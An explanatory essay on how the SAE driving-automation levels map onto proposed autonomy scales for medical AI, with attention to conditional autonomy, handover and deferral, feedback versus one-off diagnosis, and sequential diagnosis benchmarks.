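# Where the analogy between self-driving levels and autonomous medical diagnosis breaks down

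## What do the driving levels say, and what did medicine take from them?

Software that reads medical images or test results can advise a clinician, or it can issue a diagnosis that no clinician checks. Researchers have often borrowed names for the steps between these arrangements from the car industry, which sorts self-driving technology into six levels, from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5 (no human ever needs to). Versions now exist for surgery, drug dosing, radiology and dentistry. The levels are convenient because many people already have a rough idea of what a "Level 3" car is. But driving is continuous control of a moving vehicle, while a diagnosis is a single judgment whose errors may surface months or years later. This mismatch is greatest at the middle level, conditional autonomy, where a system does the whole task unsupervised but may call on a human to take over.

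### The six driving levels

The levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for the car, truck and aerospace industries. The first version of its standard J3016, issued in January 2014, added a sixth level to the top of a scheme by the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines terms but sets no requirements.

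Its central term is the *dynamic driving task*, which is what a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. That means steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave. SAE International also restricts the levels to systems that perform the task on a sustained basis, which excludes warnings and momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking. Each level divides the work between a system and a human.

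| Driving level | What the system does while engaged | What the human does | Who responds when the automation fails or reaches its limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | No sustained part of the driving | Drives | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Driver |
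| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, in set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over when alerted | User, who becomes the driver |
| 4, high automation | All the driving, in set conditions | Rides as a passenger | System |
| 5, full automation | All the driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger | System |

The "set conditions" in which an automated system is designed to work are called its *operational design domain*. One domain might be low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. The domain is independent of the level. Because its surroundings are so simple, an airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4 with far less capable technology than a Level 3 car may need on open roads in bad weather. SAE International therefore considers a level from 1 to 4 incomplete without a stated domain.

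*Fallback* is what the user or the system does when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver immediately resumes all of the driving. At Level 3, a system that detects that it is about to leave its domain, or that one of its components has failed, issues a *request to intervene*, an alert that the user should take over promptly. It keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the user time. The user then either drives on or brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state used when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of the standard's examples, a car that drives itself through freeway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and issues the alert, and the user steers around the wreck without needing to stop. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help from the user, who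 may be asleep in the driver's seat. It might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and summon help.

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for the comparison with medicine. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour, but the driver must supervise throughout, because the system cannot recognise some events and the driver has to catch them without an alert. At Level 3 nobody supervises. The user only has to stay *receptive*, which means able to turn their attention reliably to a signal. SAE International gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 user should also react to an obvious failure that triggers no alert, such as a tyre blowout, but need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. The system, rather than the human, must therefore detect the limits of the automation, and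 a system that cannot do so does not qualify as Level 3, however well it otherwise drives.

Under the standard, levels describe the roles that a manufacturer designed, so a Level 3 user who has dozed off still has the role of fallback, and no set of tests can conclusively verify a level from outside. The numbers do not rank systems by merit. SAE International calls the roles technical rather than legal, so they do not determine who caused a crash. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous", because some people use it for Level 5 alone and others for everything from Level 3 upward, but most of the medical scales use the term "levels of autonomy".

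### The medical versions

An early scale for surgery came from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), who observed in *Medical robotics* that cars had defined levels and medical robots did not, and proposed six. These run from instruments that only follow the surgeon's hand (Level 0) to a robot that performs entire operations and needs no human (Level 5), which they described as science fiction.

Scales for clinical software came soon after. In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) cite two forerunners, a 2019 review by the cardiologist Eric Topol and a 2020 proposal by Danielle Bitterman and colleagues. They cite Topol when questioning whether complete autonomy would ever be desirable in healthcare. Bitterman's group tied its levels to risk, and *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement of that proposal,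 presents them as a guide for regulation and clinical evaluation. Festor and colleagues then built their own five-level scale, numbered 0 to 4, and paired a driving example with a drug-dosing example at each level. For instance, they paired satellite navigation with software that recommends a dose, which the clinician may ignore.

*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) keeps all six driving levels and nearly all of their names, with "radiologist assistance" in place of "driver assistance". In 2026, Bergui and Stecco suggested in *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports* that every radiology report carry a footer with its level, so that patients and referring doctors can see how much of it software produced. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, June 2026) adapts the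 operational design domain into a "clinical operating domain" that covers the setting, the type of patient, the procedure and how reversible its effects are. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically or through a formal consensus process.

Each of these scales has a conditional level, or a level in the same position. Its contents vary a good deal.

| Scale | What happens at the conditional level | Who supervises there | Who is responsible |
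| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE International, cars, Level 3 | The system does all the driving within its domain, and the user takes over on request | Nobody | Not addressed, since the roles are technical |
| Yang and colleagues, medical robots, Level 3 | The robot generates strategies, a human selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out | A human, but not closely | No rule for this level; the physician keeps significant control at Levels 1 to 4 |
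| Festor and colleagues, clinical decision software, Level 3 | The software changes drug doses and alerts a human when its uncertainty is high | Nobody continuously, though human backup is available | "AI" |
| Ghuwalewala and colleagues, radiology, Level 3 | The software diagnoses under preset conditions, and a radiologist must be available to override it if they do not hold | Nobody while the conditions hold | No rule for this level |
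| Bergui and Stecco, radiology reports, Level 3 | The software drafts the complete report from the images, and a radiologist validates it | The radiologist | No rule for this level |
| Shujaat, dentistry, Level 3 | The AI executes a predefined task after the dentist starts it, with checkpoints before irreversible steps | The dentist, who can interrupt | Dentist and AI share authority |

### Where the scales disagree

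Festor and colleagues stay closest to the driving levels. Their Level 3 system works without continuous oversight and requests human input when needed. They rightly conclude that the software must therefore estimate its own uncertainty and detect states in which its output may be wrong. They accept some delay in the human's response, provided the application can tolerate it. But their examples at this level are for treatment, not diagnosis. They describe a dosing system and a mechanical ventilator that adapts to patients while weaning them off the machine, both of which adjust something over time, much as a car does. They place a diagnostic tool that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts physicians lower, at Level 1.

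Ghuwalewala and colleagues apply the conditional level to diagnosis in wording that resembles the driving standard's: the software decides within preset conditions, and a radiologist stands by in case the conditions fail. They do not specify who should notice the failure. In a Level 3 car, the system must detect it, and the car also must not engage outside its domain. Their own example suggests how hard detection could be in radiology. A model trained to detect COVID-19 on data from Hong Kong hospitals did very well on Chinese datasets but worse on German ones, where the patients were demographically different. A car's cameras can detect faded lane markings, but a scan may show no visible sign that a patient differs from the population in the model's training data.

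The same paper also places the handover to a human one level higher than the driving scale does. At its Level 4, humans intervene only in complex cases where the AI requests it. In driving, dependence on a human who answers such requests defines Level 3, and a Level 4 vehicle has to cope if nobody responds.

The dental scale departs from the original in the opposite direction. Shujaat has the dentist supervise the system throughout Level 3 and retain the power to interrupt. By the driving standard's test that is Level 2, since a human is watching for mistakes that the machine may not detect. He has a sensible reason for starting Level 3 there, which is that dental software first acts on the clinical environment at this level instead of only informing someone, as when a robotic system guides an implant along a path the dentist has approved. But the driving levels don't use that boundary, since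 even a Level 1 system physically acts on the vehicle. The hazard he singles out is supervisory neglect, in which clinicians fail to step in during an anomaly although they could. That can only be a failing where supervision is part of the job, as it is at Level 2 in cars. His Level 5 also differs from the driving standard's, because it covers full autonomy within tightly restricted settings, such as a mobile screening unit, which would be Level 4 in a car.

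Yang and colleagues sort robots mainly by who makes the decisions. At their Level 2, the surgeon marks where a line of stitches should go and monitors the robot while it sews. At Level 3, the robot devises the strategy, the human selects or approves it, and the robot can then work without close oversight. At Level 4, the robot makes medical decisions itself, but a qualified doctor supervises it, as a senior surgeon would a trainee. Supervision therefore loosens at Level 3 and returns at Level 4, the level at which a car's occupant becomes a passenger. This order makes sense if the scale measures whose judgment prevails, but not if it measures whether a human has to watch. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes a table comparing the surgical and driving levels, in which the human at surgical Level 3 selects the plan and "oversees execution". That is closer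 supervision than the original scale requires.

Other papers borrow the driving levels even more loosely. *CopilotCAD* (2024), a paper on report-writing software for radiologists, assigns Level 4 to systems whose detailed diagnostic suggestions a medical expert may refine or validate. Its examples include medical language models that require a radiologist's oversight. On the road, a system that needed such oversight would be Level 2 at most. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels for AI agents in clinics and calls its Level 3 "conditional proactive assistance". As autonomy rises, the clinician moves from doing tasks to supervising, validating the software's findings and managing exceptions. The higher levels differ from the lower ones mostly in how much the agent offers without being asked, which the driving levels do not measure.

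The differences between these scales matter because the footer that Bergui and Stecco propose would put the numbers in front of people who have to act on them. Suppose a family doctor receives a chest scan report marked "Level 3". On Bergui and Stecco's scale, a radiologist has validated the report. On Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, the software may have made the diagnosis without a radiologist's supervision, and a doctor who knows the levels from cars would assume the same. The doctor needs to know whether a qualified person looked at the scan, but can't tell from the number alone.

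The driving standard assigns only roles, and medicine added responsibility. Festor and colleagues give their table a column for who makes the final decision and bears the burden of responsibility, with "human" entered for Levels 0 to 2 and "AI" from Level 3. This makes clear who decides but not who is responsible, because software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. "AI" must therefore stand for some combination of developer, hospital and vendor that Festor and colleagues do not name. Bitterman and colleagues were more specific, writing that liability at their Level 3 should depend on whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after becoming involved as backup. Shujaat describes authority as shared but does not say how it would be divided in a dispute.

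The driving standard uses the demanding version of conditional autonomy, in which no one supervises the system but a human responds when called. This is the version worth testing against diagnosis. If a clinician checks every result, the system is only assisting with the reading, and hospitals gain little by calling it Level 3.

### How researchers score a diagnosis

A level sets out how work is divided between a person and the software. Researchers describe how well the software does its share with a few terms from diagnostic testing. These terms all assume a *reference standard*, which is the test, follow-up or expert panel that researchers treat as the truth when they score a diagnosis. It might be a biopsy for a suspicious lump, or the agreed opinion of several radiologists for a chest X-ray.

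*Prevalence* is the share of the people examined who have the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears as normal. *Negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who don't have the disease. Suppose software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

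| | Disease | No disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Software clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity comes from the "disease" column alone (90 of 100) and specificity from the "no disease" column alone (720 of 900). Negative predictive value comes from the row of cleared patients, which includes both groups (720 of 730, or about 98.6%). The other ten patients in that row have the disease but got a normal result.

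## Is a diagnosis the kind of task the driving levels describe?

The driving levels apply only to *sustained operation*, which SAE International defines as doing some or all of the driving both between and across external events. An external event is anything on the road that calls for a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a traffic sign. A system has to respond to these events as they come and keep doing its share of the driving between them. Several familiar car features don't do this, for reasons that also help to classify software that reads one scan and returns one answer.

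### What the standard leaves out

Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because the driver is driving before and after it acts, so the driver's role does not change. Warnings do not count because they neither control the vehicle nor relieve the driver of anything. Conventional cruise control can hold a speed for hours, but it does not count either because it does not respond to the car in front. Each of these features has a rough medical counterpart.

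| Car feature | Why it gets no level above 0 | Rough medical counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind-spot warning | Informs the driver but does not control the vehicle | Software that alerts a physician to a possible stroke |
| Automatic emergency braking | Acts only for a moment, and the driver keeps driving | Implanted defibrillator that shocks a dangerous heart rhythm |
| Conventional cruise control | Runs continuously but does not respond to events | Infusion pump set to a fixed rate |
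| Route navigation | Helps decide where to go, which is not part of the dynamic driving task | Software that recommends a dose |

Satellite navigation and a stroke detector, which Festor and colleagues give as examples of their Level 1, would therefore not reach Level 1 of the driving standard.

A task can be short and still count as sustained. SAE International gives levels to features that carry out a single manoeuvre, such as parking or overtaking, which may finish within a minute. Being quick or having a definite end therefore does not by itself exclude a diagnosis. Software that reads one scan differs from these driving features because it does not have to keep responding to events during the task.

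Diagnostic software is not officially "Level 0", because the standard applies only to motor vehicles on roads. Extending the levels to medicine is an analogy, and for some software it gives no clear answer. In a car, the two grounds for exclusion apply together, because a system that acts only for a moment also leaves the driver's job unchanged. In diagnosis, one can apply without the other. Software that issues a report no radiologist reads acts only once per scan, but it takes over the radiologist's whole job for that patient. The driving standard has no category for a system that acts briefly, like emergency braking, but changes the human's role much as Level 3 or 4 does.

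A defender of the medical scales could fairly reply that the task is the day's list of scans. Software that reads 200 chest X-rays in a shift responds to each one as it arrives, and it changes what the radiologist does all day. That may be enough to justify levels as a description of who does what. But in driving, each correction applies to the same vehicle as the last error, while the X-rays belong to 200 different people, so reading the 41st correctly doesn't repair a mistake on the 40th.

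### How errors shrink, or don't

Suppose a car has drifted 50 centimetres from the centre of its lane. Ten times a second, a camera measures the offset and the steering removes a fifth of it. Each step multiplies the offset by 0.8, which leaves about 5 centimetres after one second and less than 1 centimetre after two. If a crosswind also pushes the car 1 centimetre sideways at every step, an offset of *e* becomes 0.8*e* + 1 at the next step, and the offset settles at 5 centimetres, where the two are equal. Without correction, the same wind would carry the car 6 metres sideways in a minute.

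This arrangement is *feedback control*. The system acts, measures the result, and uses the remaining error to choose its next action, without needing to know what caused the error. In an example from SAE International, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and steers it back or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system detects and corrects the same deviation, then continues in a reduced mode until it can reach a minimal risk condition. Both can respond without knowing that the caliper is at fault.

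Software that classifies a scan has no such loop. It computes a score from the image, compares it with a fixed threshold and returns an answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a patient with a tumour scores 0.28. The software reports no tumour, and nothing it can observe changes as a result. It never measures how far its answer is from the truth, so it cannot reduce the error. Running it again on the same scan adds no information about the patient. Any correction has to come from a clinician's second look, another test or the course of the disease, which may take years to become apparent.

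The harm from an error also depends less on its size in diagnosis than in steering. A slightly wrong steering command puts the car slightly off line, but a score that is slightly too low can fall below the threshold and cause a cancer to be reported as normal, leaving the patient no better off than if the score had been 0.02.

The contrast is not absolute, because driving involves classification too. An automated car has to classify the objects around it, and it may well mistake a plastic bag for something solid. But it usually gets many more images as it approaches, from closer and from slightly different angles, and it can revise its answer before it has to swerve. Feedback needs time to work, though, so a car that misjudges a pedestrian two metres ahead will not get a useful second look. Feedback also removes only the errors that the sensors can measure. If the camera's estimate of the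 lane centre were off by 30 centimetres, the steering would hold the car 30 centimetres off centre while the measured error stayed at zero.

### Medical devices that do steer

Some medical systems are controllers in the full sense. Festor and colleagues describe operating-room prototypes that control a patient's sedation or blood pressure during surgery. For sedation, electrodes record the brain's electrical activity in real time, and the system raises or lowers the flow of anaesthetic in response. The clinician sets a target drug level for a part of the body, such as the brain, and the system calculates how to maintain it. An anaesthetist supervises throughout and can take control at any point.

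The driving levels fit this arrangement well. The system performs a real-time task on one patient, responds to events such as sudden bleeding, and keeps working between them. Festor and colleagues place it at their Level 2, and a driving engineer probably would too, since a human watches continuously. Their Level 3 example, the weaning ventilator, fits for similar reasons. If it reduces its support too far, the patient's breathing will often show the problem soon enough for the machine to restore that support.

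Even here, how well the driving levels fit depends on what the system measures. Festor and colleagues work on software for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The software recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. These can affect blood pressure immediately, but their effect on the kidneys may take hours or days to appear, and the patient's final outcome, which a single early dose can influence, may be weeks away. Large volumes of fluid can improve the heart's output for a while and still increase the risk of kidney failure later. A controller that holds blood pressure exactly on target could therefore be harming the patient without its readings showing it. Lane position is a much better guide to whether a car is being driven safely over the next few seconds.

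Festor and colleagues similarly distinguish between two types of machine learning. Most diagnostic software learns from labelled examples to make a single decision about the state of a patient's health. Their sepsis software uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns a strategy for a whole sequence of decisions. They consider this kind harder to prove safe. Clinicians have no agreed best treatment for sepsis to compare the software's choices with, no simulator reproduces patients accurately enough for safe trial and error, and treatment affects patients on several timescales at once. So the medical tasks that most resemble driving are not the easiest to automate. A one-off diagnosis fits the driving levels less well, but researchers can compare it with a right answer.

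### Diagnosis as a sequence of questions and tests

To diagnose a puzzling illness, doctors usually ask questions, examine the patient, order a test, and use the result to choose the next test. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that medical AI models have typically taken in the symptoms, laboratory results and images all at once and produced a diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system that works step by step, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Of all diagnostic software, this kind should be the most like a driver.

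In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it specifically. If the file doesn't contain the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper generates one that is consistent with the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't lead to the correct diagnosis. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same for both diagnoses. The researchers also add up the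 estimated cost of the tests.

MAI-DxO is a language model that plays five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold.

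The system got 83% of the journal cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to lower costs scored 81% on the journal cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would send many such patients to specialists, so the gap between the software and a whole hospital is probably smaller. Because the cases were simulated, we also can't tell whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients talk to the system and physicians assess them independently.

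MAI-DxO does have part of the driver's feedback loop. Its actions determine what it learns next, and it can abandon a wrong idea before the idea does any harm. In cases where it disagreed with an ordinary language model, Nori and colleagues found that it often looked for evidence against its current theory and changed course, while the ordinary model tended to keep its first diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The ordinary model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered toxins available on the ward in its first round and asked about them. The patient admitted drinking the sanitiser, and a blood test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

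But a test result can't show how far a diagnosis is from the right answer, as a camera can show how far a car is from its proper place in the lane, because the right answer is still unknown. A blood test may make one condition more likely and another less so, but if the result happens to fit a wrong theory, the system only becomes more confident in it. Having a panel member argue against the leading diagnosis is a sensible precaution, but that member has the same evidence as the others.

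The sequence also ends in what Nori and colleagues call "a one-time commitment to a final diagnosis". The system chooses when to make it, so it can err by stopping too early. In the benchmark, a judge then marks the diagnosis against an answer key, which a hospital does not have. The case file is complete before the consultation starts, so the benchmark does not run in real time and the patient cannot deteriorate while waiting for a scan. The researchers list delays to results among the things a practical system would have to consider. None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so sending the patient home without further tests was never the correct response.

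Sequential diagnosis therefore makes the analogy hold for the work-up but not for the conclusion. The system still makes a single judgment, later and on better evidence, but nothing in the process will correct it afterward.

A diagnosis can also be repeated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses of emergency patients at three points between triage and hospital admission. The model made a fresh judgment at each point. Other systems continue past the first diagnosis. The Chinese science journalist 冯 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, describes Google's AMIE, which reasons across several visits and tracks both the disease and the patient's response to treatment. In a simulated study of 100 multi-visit scenarios, AMIE matched 21 general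 practitioners at reasoning about how to manage patients, and its choices of treatments and tests were more precise.

Repeated visits provide feedback, because a treatment that fails is evidence that the diagnosis may be wrong. This feedback is much weaker than what a car gets. It arrives after days or weeks instead of a tenth of a second, and it can mislead, since many illnesses improve whatever the doctor prescribes. It is also less likely when the software wrongly clears someone. That person may not get the treatment and follow-up appointment that usually come after a diagnosis, and has little reason to return until symptoms appear.

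## Can a clinician take over a diagnosis as a driver takes over a car?

A person in a Level 3 car can stop watching the road but may have to take over driving within seconds. The nearest medical equivalent is *deferral*, in which diagnostic software leaves a case undecided and passes it to a clinician. In both, a human takes over from a machine, but the driver takes over a moving car, while the clinician receives a case that nobody has yet diagnosed. This difference affects how much time the human has and what can go wrong in the meantime.

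### The handover in a car

In one of SAE International's examples of a Level 3 handover, a radar sensor fails and the car can no longer detect objects reliably. The car issues a request to intervene and slows down, but keeps driving for several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way.

The driving standard gives no exact time for this. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding numbers for the approval of cars that keep their lane without supervision. It applies to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. If the user of a car travelling at a steady 60 km/h ignores the alert, the sequence is as follows.

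| Time after the alert | What happens | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The car shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its built-in screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 67 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car starts to stop itself and switches on its hazard lights | 167 m |
| About 14 seconds | The car reaches a standstill, if it brakes at the normal limit of 4 m/s² | About 200 m |

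At 130 km/h, the same sequence takes about 19 seconds and covers more than half a kilometre. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. When a limit is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must alert the user early enough that it can still stop before that point if the user does nothing.

The car also has to check that the user is ready to take over. It issues the takeover alert if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It gives a warning if it has detected fewer than two signs that the user is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. After at most 15 seconds of that warning, it issues the takeover alert. If the user responds to the alert only by taking hold of the wheel, the car confirms that they are attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, before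 it hands over control.

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, measured from the alert or hazard until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no need to hurry. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so people who rarely have to take over may be slower than the typical volunteer.

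A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand the traffic, so ten seconds may be less generous than it looks. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean. The studies it compared recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, that left about 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 seconds drivers took to respond. However, drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm.

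### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the only companies selling Level 3 cars in Germany, both removed the feature from their 2026 flagship models. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand for dropping it from the revised 7 Series, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* put the expected price of its Level 2 replacement at €1,450. The replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to keep watching the road.

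Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and US rules, which vary by state. The US version had worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (August 2026) reported that Stellantis had also shelved its Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand.

Neither flagship appears to have regained Level 3 since. In November, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) described a supervised Level 2 system that Mercedes-Benz would start offering to selected Californian owners in December. Reports conflict on the company's longer-term plans. WardsAuto described work on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, while Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026) reported in November that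 the company was pausing Level 3 development. Other manufacturers are still working towards Level 3. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver them in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

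The companies' withdrawals suggest that customers will not pay much for a system that works only in traffic jams and still needs them in the driver's seat. Diagnostic software that handles only a few easy cases could be equally hard to sell to a hospital. The withdrawals are not evidence that the handover is unsafe, because none of the companies blamed drivers for failing to take over.

Level 3 driving requires backup hardware that autonomous diagnosis would not. Mercedes-Benz's next Level 3 system will need duplicate steering, braking and power, according to WardsAuto, because a car has to stay under control even after something breaks. If diagnostic software fails, it can stop, and a clinician can still read the scan.

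### What the clinician receives

| | Level 3 car | Software that defers a scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is available | A user in the driver's seat, whom the car monitors | A clinician who may be in the next room, at home, or off duty until morning |
| What is in progress | A moving car | Possibly a disease, which the software does not control |
| What the human takes over | A car that is still in its lane | A scan without a diagnosis, perhaps with some markings |
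| How much time there is | Seconds, which the car can estimate from speed and distance | Minutes to months, depending on what is wrong with the patient |
| What reveals a failure | The alert, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre | Usually only the software's decision to defer |
| The safe stopped state | The car at a standstill | An undecided case, provided that the patient can wait |

The time available for a takeover is harder to judge in diagnosis because it depends on what the diagnosis is. A shadow on a chest X-ray could be an old scar, which can wait indefinitely, or a collapsed lung, which may need treatment within an hour. If software cannot distinguish between the two, it also cannot determine how soon a clinician needs to see the scan. A hospital can set the deadline according to the most urgent condition the scan might plausibly show, but it will then treat many harmless cases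 as urgent.

The cues differ even more. A driver can feel a burst tyre pull the car to one side, even without an alert. When software confidently reports a tumour as normal tissue, it produces the same kind of report as it does for a healthy patient. Because its own estimate of uncertainty is low, it does not refer the case to the clinician on standby, who never learns that they needed to take over.

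Cars make silent errors too. The vehicle-safety engineer Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, points out that many people wrongly think a Level 3 user is supposed to catch objects that a working system has missed. If the car fails to detect a stationary lorry, it won't prompt the user to take over. Koopman also doubts that users will reliably notice even "evident" faults. He has seen people drive on with a flat tyre or with smoke pouring from the engine, and someone absorbed in a film is likely to be even less observant. The physical cue is therefore weaker than the driving standard assumes. But a car that misses a lorry crashes within seconds, which reveals the error, while a missed tumour gives no such signal at the time.

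### When the case can wait

Deferral looks like a Level 3 handover because the software requests human help. Whether it counts as Level 3 depends on what happens if the human is slow to respond.

Koopman considers several ways to make a Level 3 car safe. A manufacturer could monitor users closely enough to be sure that they can take over. It could also restrict the car to places where stopping in its lane is acceptably safe, and make sure that it stops after any relevant failure. Or it could build a car that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, whatever goes wrong. Koopman notes that this last car is Level 4 by definition, because its safety no longer depends on the user. Under the driving standard, a car that can pull onto a clear shoulder by itself but needs the user when there is no shoulder is still Level 3.

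Suppose software reads screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms, and leaves the scans it cannot classify for a radiologist to read over the next few days. Women usually have these examinations a year or more apart, so a delay of a few days should do very little harm. Because the software doesn't need anyone to respond promptly, by Koopman's reasoning it reaches a safe state on its own and belongs at Level 4 within this narrow domain.

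Software can be Level 4 even if it leaves some of its work to a radiologist. SAE International describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus, parks at the side of the road, and waits for a human to drive it back to its yard by remote control. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it was safe before the human got involved. A radiologist who later reads a mammogram that the software deferred is in the same position as the remote driver.

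The argument depends on the undecided case being safe. Koopman observes that a car on the shoulder is not entirely safe, and a deferred scan is safe only if someone reads it in time. Suppose the software defers 40 scans a day and the radiologists have time for 30 of them. After 20 working days, 200 scans are waiting, and a newly deferred one will take almost seven working days to reach the front of the queue. Deferring a scan has become less safe because the hospital has too few radiologists, even though the software has not changed.

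Level 4 is also less of an achievement than it sounds. Koopman imagines a car that pulls over every kilometre and expects its occupant to drive it back up to speed. Such a car could legitimately be Level 4, even though nobody would want it. Software that defers nine in ten scans to a clinician could also qualify. To judge whether the software is useful, a hospital needs to know what share of cases it decides and how often those decisions are wrong, and the level doesn't indicate either.

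### A suspected stroke at night

Some diagnoses have to be made quickly. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital at 2 a.m. with slurred speech and a weak right arm. A clot may be blocking an artery in his brain, or an artery may be bleeding. If the cause is a clot, more of his brain dies while he waits, so a drug that dissolves clots works better the sooner doctors give it. But the drug can kill a patient who is bleeding, so someone has to check a brain scan first.

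The hospital uses software to check these scans at night, and a radiologist reads only the ones it defers. This time the software cannot reach a result, so a radiologist has to read the scan. The delay depends mainly on where the radiologist is, as these invented but plausible figures illustrate.

| Arrangement | Software runs | Radiologist opens the scan | Radiologist reads it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
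| No software, radiologist in the hospital | – | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Software, radiologist in the hospital | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Software, radiologist asleep at home | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 42 minutes |

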